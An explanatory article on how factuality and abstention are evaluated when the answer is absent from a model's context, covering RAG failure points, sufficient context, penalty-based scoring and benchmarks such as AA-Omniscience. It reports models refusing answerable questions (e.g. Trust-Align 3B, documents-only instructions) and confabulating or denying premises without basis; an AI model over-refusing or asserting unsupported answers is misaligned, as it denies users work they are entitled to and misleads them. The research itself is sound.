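# Factuality evaluation when the answer is not in the model's context

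## What does it mean for the answer to lie outside the model's context?

Factuality evaluation tests whether a language model's statements are true. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer other text, and people constantly ask such programs factual questions. Checking a reply is fairly easy when the answer is in a document the model was just given, but otherwise it is much less clear what to expect of the model and how to grade its reply.

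A model's context is the text it can read while answering: the instructions, the question and any accompanying documents. Anything else it uses in a reply comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights alone. It ends around the knowledge cut-off, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing.

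In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question, without documents or search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of tests from Google with a closed-book part, where a typical question is about the boiling point of triphosgene. Every answer in that part appears in Wikipedia, which all large models are assumed to train on. The reference answer is the one the test's makers consider correct and grade against (for triphosgene, 206 °C, with 203 to 206 accepted). The grader is usually an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the reply with the reference answer. Other parts of the suite give the model a search engine, or a document that it must use as its only source. Scores are hard to interpret without knowing which setting produced them. Claude 4.5 Opus got 31% of the closed-book questions right and 73% of the search questions, but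 the gap is not a clean measure of what search adds because the two sets of questions differ.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automatically puts documents into the context. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Before any question arrives, the system cuts each document into short passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, ranks the passages by their similarity to it and keeps the top few. It trims these to fit and passes them to the model, which writes the answer without access to the rest of the collection.

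### Four places where the answer can be missing

The complaint that "the model didn't have the answer" covers four situations with different remedies.

The retrieved passages may lack the answer although the collection contains it. Barnett and colleagues, who drew on three systems for researchers, students and biomedical questions, saw this happen when the right document ranked too low to make the cut, and also when the system found the document and then dropped it while condensing the results. Decent search does not abolish the problem. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. For the 700 questions that the searchable pages could answer, the search placed the passage behind the question among its five results in 91.0% of cases. In the remaining 9% the model faced a nominally answerable question without the passage from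 which the question came. (Sometimes the passage does reach the model and the model overlooks the answer. The user sees the same bad reply, but nothing was missing.)

The collection itself may lack the answer, in which case better search won't help and somebody has to add a document. Thakur and colleagues created this situation deliberately by freezing the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and writing 300 questions from pages that appeared later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides, an item the wiki did not document until July 2025. The frozen pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so a search for the copper kind returns plenty of closely related text but no answer. Barnett and colleagues had already noticed that when a question is close to a collection's subject but the collection doesn't contain the answer, a system can reply when it should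 decline.

The weights may lack the answer, and this has nothing to do with what the collection holds. Removing a fact from the searchable pages does not remove it from a model that trained on those pages last year. It is also harder to establish than it sounds, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked models every question eight times and took $g(q)$, the share of correct replies among those they could grade. They count a fact $f$ as encoded if at least one strongly primed task succeeds, for instance completing the original Wikipedia passage from the point just before the fact:

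$$\exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the set of primed tasks. A model knows the fact only if it succeeds on every one of four ordinary questions $Q_f$, two in each direction:

$$\forall q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The direction of a question matters because a model may be able to say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out intermediate reasoning, which developers call thinking. All these facts came from Wikipedia, one of the best-covered sources, so the share encoded would presumably be far lower for facts from a company's internal handbook.

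A wrong closed-book answer therefore shows only that recall failed under one wording, not that the model lacks the fact. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction with three nested sets of knowledge: what a model gets right under the wordings tested, what at least one possible wording could elicit from its weights, and what humans know. Testers can observe only the first set.

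Finally, the answer, or part of it, may be missing from what the grader sees. Reference answers are short. Suppose the reference is "Oasis" and a model replies "Oasis, a band from Manchester". The addition is true, but a grader who holds only the one-word reference cannot confirm it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formalize the two verdicts that are possible here. Let $a$ be the answer, $R$ the set of reference answers, and $R \models c$ mean that the references give sufficient evidence for a claim $c$. A value of 1 marks a hallucination:

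$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff R \not\models c \ \text{ for some claim } c \text{ in } a$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff R \models \neg c \ \text{ for some claim } c \text{ in } a, \text{ or some specific claim in } a \text{ is false}$$

The upper rule counts any claim that the references don't support as a hallucination. The lower rule counts only claims that contradict the references and specific claims (a date, a name, a number) that are false. Both rules accept "Oasis" on its own, and both reject a wrong band or a false added detail. They differ on "from Manchester", which only the upper rule labels a hallucination. If a benchmark is meant to measure truth but is graded by the upper rule, it will penalize models for adding correct details that the references don't support.

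### The context against the weights

Absence from the context and absence from the weights matter most for the model's own behavior. The table shows the combinations of the two. Its entries apply to a model that learned the older facts about Minecraft in training and has a knowledge cut-off before July 2025.

| | Answer in the weights | Answer not in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the context | "What does a skeleton horse drop when killed?", with the wiki page on skeleton horses. Response wanted: bones. | "How many armor points does copper horse armor provide?", with the newer wiki page. Response wanted: 4, read from the page. |
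| Answer not in the context | "What does a skeleton horse drop when killed?", with passages about saddles. Response wanted: bones, from memory, if the instructions allow it. | "How many armor points does copper horse armor provide?", with pages on the older kinds of armor. Response wanted: an admission that the model lacks the answer. |

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced the grid in *Divide-Then-Align* and used it to train RAG systems to decline to answer when they should. They placed a question on the "in the weights" side if a large enough share of sampled closed-book answers was correct, and had GPT-4o judge whether the retrieved passages contained or directly implied the answer. "I don't know" is the preferred response only in the bottom right corner. In that corner they train against even the correct answer, arguing that rewarding a correct answer given without evidence encourages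 speculation. This is reasonable if the aim is to discourage guessing in general, though it looks perverse for any single question.

In practice, many questions fall in the corners. For Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 1,241 of 3,610 test questions from the Natural Questions collection fell in the bottom right. For the larger Llama 2 13B, 1,978 of about 11,100 questions from the TriviaQA collection fell in the bottom left, where a system that declines whenever its passages lack the answer would fail to use knowledge it had. Newer models hold more knowledge in their weights, so the proportions will have shifted.

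Sun and colleagues write the reach of the whole system as a union,

$$KB_{\text{rag}} = KB_{\text{param}} \cup KB_{r},$$

meaning the questions that the model can answer alone plus those whose answer the passages contain. That is a little too tidy. Some questions need one fact from each side. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give the example of a question about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passages name the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model that remembers the roles and not the film's cast can answer by combining the two, although the union formula would put the question beyond it. The better test is whether both sources together support an answer, which is how Thakur and colleagues phrase it.

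Failure in the bottom right corner takes more than one form. Shown only older pages, the model Gemma 4 31B replied to the copper armor question that the text did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether such armor exists. This is an abstention, a response acknowledging that the model lacks the answer. Qwen3 32B, with thinking switched on, replied that the armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and so provides 0 points. This is a premise denial, an ungrounded assertion that the thing in the question does not exist. Llama 3.3 70B, without any passages, answered 8, which is a confabulation, a specific answer with no support from the context or from knowledge. Pages from March 2025 cannot establish what exists in July, so the premise denial is ungrounded even though it can sound cautious. Thakur and colleagues fault such denials even when they happen to be correct,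 because the model had no basis for them.

The bottom left corner includes the condition "if the instructions allow it" because many tests and real systems require the model to use only the supplied documents. Under that rule, answering "bones" from memory is a violation, and the desired response is that the documents don't contain the answer.

### True but unsupported, supported but false

Two standards explain that reversal. An answer is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with the supplied documents, whether or not those documents are true. Most documents are mostly right, so an answer that meets one standard usually meets the other, and it takes an artificial case to show the difference.

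*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model replies "Paris, France", the reply is true but unfaithful to the document. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) provides the opposite case, with a passage claiming that wood is magnetic and a multiple-choice question on why a tree branch floats. The answer "Wood is magnetic" is false but faithful to the passage. *FaithEval* counts it as correct because the instructions restrict the model to the context, while a factuality test would fail it. Both verdicts are reasonable because a lawyer summarizing a witness statement needs answers that are faithful to the statement, while a pupil revising physics needs answers that are true.

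Ordinary cases are less clear. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2024) describes an employer who gives a model the application of a student called Gary and asks about relevant experience for a YouTube interview. The application mentions an Instagram account with more than 100,000 followers. A response could add that Gary has a YouTube channel, because popular people on Instagram often have one. The documents neither support this nor rule it out. Lee and colleagues also fail a response that omits Gary's appearance in a magazine, because their strict standard requires the model to use every necessary fact in the documents and add none from its weights.

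A grader can check faithfulness using only the supplied documents, but checking factuality requires an authority outside the model, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. They reserve the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the input or the training data. If a model with a September 2023 training cut-off gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, they would call the answer out of date and therefore factually wrong, but not a hallucination. Ming and colleagues use "factual hallucination" for any departure from established world knowledge, which would include the Tokyo answer, so published hallucination figures are comparable only where the definitions match.

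### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues propose that a context $C$ is sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if there exists some answer $A'$ that is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$. "Plausible" means that $A'$ is the right kind of thing, such as a location when the question is about a birthplace, even if it is not true. This standard falls between requiring the context to contain the reference answer word for word, which is too crude, and requiring only that it be relevant, which is too weak.

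*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the idea with a trivia question: which famous laboratory housed room 404, which held the central database of error messages and gave the "Page Not Found" error its number? A text placing room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient. A text explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page, perhaps because of a typing mistake in the address, is insufficient, even though it is highly relevant and a search engine could well rank it near the top. Ming and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a passage reports the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who used public transport in 2015, and the question matches the passage except that it asks about 2009.

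The definition requires only that some answer exists, so a judge can apply it without a reference answer, using only the question and the context. This means a language model can make the judgment in a running system, where no reference is available.

Entailment, the older notion, tests whether the context $C$ implies that the answer to $Q$ is a fixed reference answer $A$. If it does, the context is sufficient. But a sufficient context may not entail $A$, because $A$ may be wrong or may concern a different person who shares a name with the one the context describes. Joren and colleagues found the expected asymmetry in a comparison on 115 hand-labeled cases. When an entailment checker labeled a context sufficient, it was right 94% of the time, but it missed 27% of the sufficient contexts.

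The passage on magnetic wood counts as sufficient because $A'$ need not be true. A system with sufficient context can answer from its documents, but those documents may be wrong.

Read literally, the formula is also too generous. If one document names the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and another names it William Shakespeare, a plausible answer exists twice over. The plain-language version closes this gap by requiring a definitive answer and by classing incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory contexts as insufficient. Three further rules settle the awkward cases:

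- Answers may combine up to four steps, but every link must be in the context. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not reveal where Bob was born. Add that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, and it does.
- When the question is ambiguous, the context must both separate the readings and answer them. For "What sport does Mia play?", a text in which Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball is sufficient.
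- When the context itself leaves several answers open, it must also contain something to decide between them. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle Ali's country, since there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes France almost certain.

The Ali case is hard to reconcile with the rule about Bob. The text doesn't rule out a railway from Texas to France, so the reader has to rely on general knowledge to know there isn't one. The definition has to allow some background knowledge, or hardly any context would be sufficient. But it doesn't specify how much, so two careful judges could label the same passage differently.

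## How should an answer be scored when the model could not look it up?

A model that receives only a question can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. Let $c$, $w$ and $a$ be the numbers of questions that end in each of these ways, and $N = c + w + a$ the total. The common scores are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{c+w}{N}$$

$$\text{selective accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+w} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{w+a}$$

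Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Coverage is the share that it answers at all, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Among the questions the model did not get right, the hallucination rate is the share that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The lower three rows of the table follow from the upper three.

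| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Coverage | 37% | 97% |
| Selective accuracy | 43% | 21% |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 97% |

o4-mini wins on accuracy, the figure that developers often quote for this test, although nearly four in five of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini is wrong far less often, but leaves almost two-thirds of the questions unanswered.

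Other tests define the hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which compares models' descriptions of things with reference descriptions, reports it as a share of all responses. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both answered 38.80% of its questions correctly, and their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%. The formula above would give 49% and 96%.

None of these ratios reveals whether a particular abstention was justified. GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*, which could be modesty or a waste of knowledge. To tell these apart, a test has to mix questions that the model has the means to answer with questions that it doesn't, and score the two groups separately:

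$$\text{correct abstention rate} = \frac{\text{unanswerable questions on which the model admits it lacks the answer}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}$$

$$\text{answerable attempt rate} = \frac{\text{answerable questions that the model attempts}}{\text{all answerable questions}}$$

Thakur and colleagues report both the correct abstention rate and the attempt rate for their Minecraft questions, along with the accuracy of the answers, because a model can easily reach 100% on either rate alone. A model that always declines has a perfect correct abstention rate but an attempt rate of zero. Real models show a weaker form of this trade-off. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, found that models that often abstain on these also tend to abstain more on concepts that do exist.

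### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts $k$ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,k,$$

which is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

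Plain accuracy sets the penalty $k$ to 0, so the threshold is 0 and a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts. Under plain accuracy, it earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. With a penalty of 1, the same guess loses 363/365 of a point on average.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a test awards only 1 or 0, and gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. This matters because developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and models. The team examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The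 tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge to score replies to real chats out of ten. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user. An honest "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4.

This argument concerns why false answers persist. The same paper has a separate, statistical account of how they arise in training.

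### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to print the rule with the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and add that a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. The 2025 paper gives 2, a misprint.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national school examinations use them. Telling the model the penalty is less common. Without that information, developers have to guess how cautious their model should be, and the level of caution that scores best varies from test to test. If every question states its confidence threshold for answering, one model can in principle score best on all the tests by answering more freely when the penalty for mistakes is low. The team wants these instructions added to the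 benchmarks that developers already compete on, since separate hallucination tests rarely reach the main leaderboards.

The 2026 version of the work calls such questions "open rubric" and mostly states the rule as a reward: 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for abstaining, and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the same incentive on another scale, since subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$.

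Kalai and colleagues then tried this scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a precaution in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The precaution lowered GPT-5's plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but with a stated penalty of 1 it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models improved as well. It also raised scores with a stated penalty of 0, but there the models were told never to abstain, so they picked the better of their two answers instead.

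Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the precaution. When each wrong answer lost 1 point, Grok 4 scored 0.02 if the penalty was not stated and 0.22 if it was. But the models did not adjust nearly enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so each would have done better by declining every question.

One objection to stating a confidence threshold in the test is that ordinary users hardly ever state one, so a test without it is closer to real use. The operator of a system could supply this information instead. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach by putting the payoffs into the prompt of a model already in service, without changing the model.

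It is unclear whether models can learn to follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty builds in one attitude to risk, and that an earlier attempt to train models on targets stated in the prompt did not make them behave differently for different targets. It proposes a training method to fix this. Together with the negative totals above, these findings suggest that models can only partly follow stated thresholds, which seems a good reason to test this ability.

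Offering a way out may also tempt a model to take it too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gives a logic puzzle that GPT-5.4-nano solved in five correct steps when it had to choose between true and false. Given "Unknown" as a third option, the model chose that, and it solved the puzzle again once the option was gone. Everything needed was in the prompt, so the case is some distance from a forgotten fact. For forgotten facts, the SimpleQA runs allow a rough estimate. When the instructions told GPT-5-mini to guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%, its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. So only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right. The model had withheld some knowledge, but most of its abstentions were sound. (Its accuracy also passed that of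 o4-mini, which scored 20.2% under the same instruction.)

Three outcomes are also too few to capture some differences between answers. "Sometime in autumn" is a better reply about a birthday than a confident wrong date, and a refusal that tells the user where to look is better than one that doesn't, but three-way scoring can't reflect either difference. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that three outcomes are still better than two. They also argue that search won't eliminate the problem. It reduces errors, but when it doesn't find a convincing answer, a test scored only on accuracy still rewards guessing.

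### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test that takes a point away for a wrong answer. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped ambiguous ones. It also tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard, so a model's error rate on this test is not an estimate of its error rate in ordinary use.

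Models answer without documents or tools, under instructions to answer only if confident and with a note that abstaining is better than being wrong. These instructions are vaguer than a stated confidence threshold. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, but may well decline because of them.

An LLM judge then assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu (British thermal units) per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. With $N$ now including the partly correct answers, the headline figure is

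$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - w}{N},$$

and the hallucination rate is $w/(N-c)$. A partly correct answer therefore scores 0, like an abstention, and since it enlarges the denominator without adding an error, it lowers the hallucination rate.

The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calls the index "Net Score". Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Because the net score is correct minus wrong, the model must have been wrong on about 12% of the questions. The remaining 9% were partly correct or not attempted, and the hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. (The published figures are whole numbers, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

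Compare an invented, more cautious model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 2 wrongly, and declines 48.

| | Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 79% | 50% |
| Wrong | 12% | 2% |
| Partly correct or abstained | 9% | 48% |
| Net score | 67 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on accuracy and net score, while the cautious model ranks first by a wide margin on hallucination rate. The net score ranking depends on the penalty. At a penalty of $k$, Claude Fable 5.2 scores $79 - 12k$ and the cautious model scores $50 - 2k$, so the cautious model leads when $k$ is above 2.9. It leads by 44 to 43 at a penalty of 3 and by 32 to −29 at a penalty of 9. These scores assume that the models' answers don't change with the penalty, but Claude Fable 5.2 might abstain more if its instructions stated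 the higher penalty.

The cautious model is realistic. The lowest hallucination rate in the current edition is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Neither has one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so their accuracy can't be much above 66%. Next is LFM3-1.7B at 8%, which means it gave wrong answers to at most 8% of all the questions. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters can hardly have known the answers to most of the rest, so it must have declined many of them.

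A model's hallucination rate can rise while it gives fewer wrong answers. When the test appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index among 36 models, at 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gave its hallucination rate as 48%, which implies that it answered about 31% of all questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate but well under half as many wrong answers, because there are far fewer questions it can't answer correctly. The new edition of the test also dropped questions that had become too easy, so the comparison understates the improvement. The share of all questions answered wrongly is more useful for choosing a model than the hallucination rate, which describes how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

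At launch only three models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that no real model came close to declining everything, since the lowest coverage was 42% and the next lowest 65%. It is harder to defend using the same penalty everywhere. Kalai and colleagues note that a 50% threshold does not suit every use, though it is arguably better than a threshold of zero, and they contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with inventing a load limit for an elevator. Artificial Analysis would not apply penalties everywhere either. Its announcement argues that nobody should make up facts, but that in coding an attempt that might fail is still useful. That is hard to reconcile with the proposal to add confidence thresholds to SWE-bench. The dispute is about who finds the error, because a failed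 software patch wastes little effort if an automatic check catches it and much more if an engineer has to.

### Does an answer from memory pass?

When a system does supply the model with documents, test makers have to decide how to score a correct answer that the documents do not contain, such as "bones" for the skeleton horse when all the passages are about saddles.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,719 requests, each with a document and an instruction to rely on that document alone. A response fails if it contains a single informative claim without a basis in the prompt, even if the claim is true. Since a model could avoid this by saying very little, a second check disqualifies evasive responses. For example, when asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue.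 This reply is faithful to the document but useless, so it counts as inaccurate. In the terms used above, the penalty is 0, because evasive and unsupported responses both score nothing. That is defensible here, since people wrote the requests so that the document could answer them, and declining is never the right response.

Thakur and colleagues let models use their own knowledge, but they also tested the stricter rule on a subset of their questions. They gave nine configurations of six models one passage per question and told them to answer only from that passage. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. When the instructions let them use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable ones. The supplied passage was the one the question was based on in only 46% of cases, so a model that followed the documents-only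 instruction had to decline many questions even if it knew the answers. A high correct abstention rate under that instruction may therefore reflect instruction-following more than an ability to recognize what the model doesn't know.

The difference in rules does not excuse every refusal. Trust-Align 3B is a small model trained to decline whenever the documents do not state the answer. On the Minecraft questions, with five passages each, it had a correct abstention rate of 89.3%, against 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The search had found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so most of the model's refusals to answer them were mistakes even under the rule it was trained on.

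A model that is allowed to answer from memory can be right by luck. Some of the Minecraft questions ask whether a new copper tool accepts an enchantment that iron tools accept. A model can guess correctly by analogy, but Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure to abstain, because neither the old pages nor the model's training establishes the answer. AA-Omniscience gives any lucky guess a full point. This does little harm when scores are averaged over thousands of questions, because the penalties for wrong guesses offset the points from lucky ones. A correct abstention rate has no such penalty, so its definition has to exclude lucky guesses.

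### Does denying the premise count as abstaining?

When a model denies the premise of an answerable question, Thakur and colleagues count the reply as an attempt and exclude it from the correct abstention rate, whether or not a guess follows. One example is Qwen3 32B's answer of "0 armor points" for copper horse armor, which it did not recognize. *AbstentionBench* (2025) is more lenient. It instructs its LLM judge to count pointing out problems in the user's question as abstention, so a plain denial would probably pass. *PhantomBench* asks about things that do not exist, so a denial is correct.

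A denial might deserve leniency because it at least warns the user that something is wrong with the question. But it is also a claim about the world, and in the copper armor example that claim is false. A player who has just seen the armor in the game will ignore the denial. Thakur and colleagues worry more about AI agents, which may use the "0 armor points" in their next step without noticing that nothing supports it.

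The same sentence can be correct about an invented item and wrong about a new one, so a judge can't label it from the wording alone. The stricter rule makes sense wherever the world may have changed since the model's training. It is somewhat harsh here because the instructions did not warn the models that the game might contain newer items. Nobody has tested whether such a warning would reduce the denials.

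How denials are labeled affects the conclusions as well as the scores. When Thakur and colleagues redid their counts with denials treated as abstentions, their findings about retrieval held, but those about thinking and about newer models changed. Anyone who claims that thinking makes models worse at admitting ignorance therefore needs to state the labeling rule they used.

All these labels depend on the grader knowing the answer. FactBench, a benchmark built on prompts from real users, covers cases where the grader might not know it. Its checker splits a long reply into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and labels it supported, unsupported or undecidable. "Undecidable" means that the evidence was inconclusive, not that the model declined to make a claim. There is no neutral way to score these claims. Suppose a reply has six supported claims, one unsupported and three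 undecidable. If the undecidable claims count as wrong, the error rate is 40%, and the model is penalized for true statements on obscure subjects. If they are excluded, the rate is 14%, and a model can improve its score by adding claims nobody can check.

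## How do test makers ensure that the answer is really absent?

A correct abstention rate is accurate only if the questions labeled unanswerable really are. If a model finds an answer to one of them, it loses points for giving it. One sentence is enough to show that a text contains an answer, but to show that it doesn't, somebody has to rule out every paraphrase and every combination of facts in the documents. They also have to rule out that the answer is stored in the model's weights. Test makers have several ways of doing this, but none is completely reliable.

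### Questions written to have no answer

The oldest approach is to have people write questions that a given text doesn't answer. For the reading test SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowd workers to read Wikipedia paragraphs and write such questions, and collected 53,775. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give.

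Two rules made the questions difficult. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, or a program could identify the unanswerable ones by counting the words they shared with the text. The paragraph also had to contain a decoy of the right type, here the name of an act, or a program could rule out an answer because nothing in the text fit. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions matched the decoys exactly. Unanswerable questions made automatically were much easier to detect. The best system scored 67.6 out of 100 on the hand-written set, 83.0 when the unanswerable questions came from pairing a question with the wrong paragraph, and 89.6 when they came from swapping words by rule.

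Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions and found that 7 did have an answer in the paragraph. A larger problem today is that this method ensures only that the answer is missing from the paragraph. That hardly mattered in 2018, when such systems picked their answers out of the text they were given. But a current model may well be able to name the whaling treaty (the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling) without the paragraph's help, in which case the question is unanswerable only if the model is required to use the paragraph alone.

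### Passages that lack the answer

Another method is to take questions with known answers and withhold the passages that contain those answers. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write questions about recent news stories and checked the answers by hand. They then searched the web for each question, cut the pages into passages and sorted these by whether they contained the answer. In the "negative rejection" part of the test, the model gets only passages without the answer. For example, a model asked who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature might get only reports about the 2021 prize, and it should decline to answer.

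The team chose recent news so that the models would not already know the answers. This no longer works, because any current model can recall that Annie Ernaux won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. The main score also counted a rejection only if the model produced one prescribed sentence, so a sensible reply that the reports covered only 2021 would have failed.

Sorting passages is also a weak point. A passage can contain the words of the answer without answering the question, or answer the question in other words. Joren and colleagues measured how often this happens while looking for an automatic way to rate whether a context is sufficient. They drew 115 pairs of question and context from four standard question collections and labeled them by hand. They deliberately made the set difficult, with plenty of closely related text even where the answer was missing, and compared five ways of reproducing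 the labels.

| Method | Needs the reference answer? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller model built for grading | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | No | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment checker | Yes | 82.6% |
| Looking for the reference answer in the text | Yes | 80.9% |

The rates that Joren and colleagues give for each method imply that 62 of the 115 contexts were sufficient. The reference answer appeared in 54 contexts, of which 7 were insufficient, and it was missing from 15 sufficient contexts. In a test of abstention, a test maker who only searched the text for the answer would wrongly present those 15 as unanswerable. Gemini with one worked example made eight errors, labelling four sufficient contexts as insufficient and four insufficient contexts as sufficient. The sample is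 small, so this result is compatible with an accuracy from about 87% to 96%.

The rater's judgments also cast doubt on questions that are supposed to have answers. Each question in the Musique dataset chains together two to four simpler ones and comes with 20 snippets of text. Joren and colleagues ran the rater on a random sample of the questions that Musique's makers labeled answerable, and it rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of them. They had cut each context off at 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but raising the limit to 10,000 made practically no difference, so the missing text doesn't explain the result. The true share could still be a good deal lower, because chained questions are harder to judge. The rater wrongly rejected only 4 of the 62 sufficient contexts in the labeled set, but none of the labeled cases came from Musique. Even if the true share were half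 as high, a test that treated every abstention on these questions as a mistake would mark many justified abstentions wrong.

### Breaking a question that works

A test maker can also alter an answerable question so that it can no longer be answered. Each unanswerable question then has an answerable version to compare it with, which makes it easier to tell whether the alteration caused a difference in a model's behavior.

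*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses 176 instructions, called levers, to alter a question or its passage. One original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The passage says the company gained a foothold there in 1611, and the reference answer is 1611. The altered version asks only about "the company" and adds to the passage a sentence about the Dutch East India Company's posts in India. Two companies now fit the question, so the model should decline to answer and give ambiguity as its reason.

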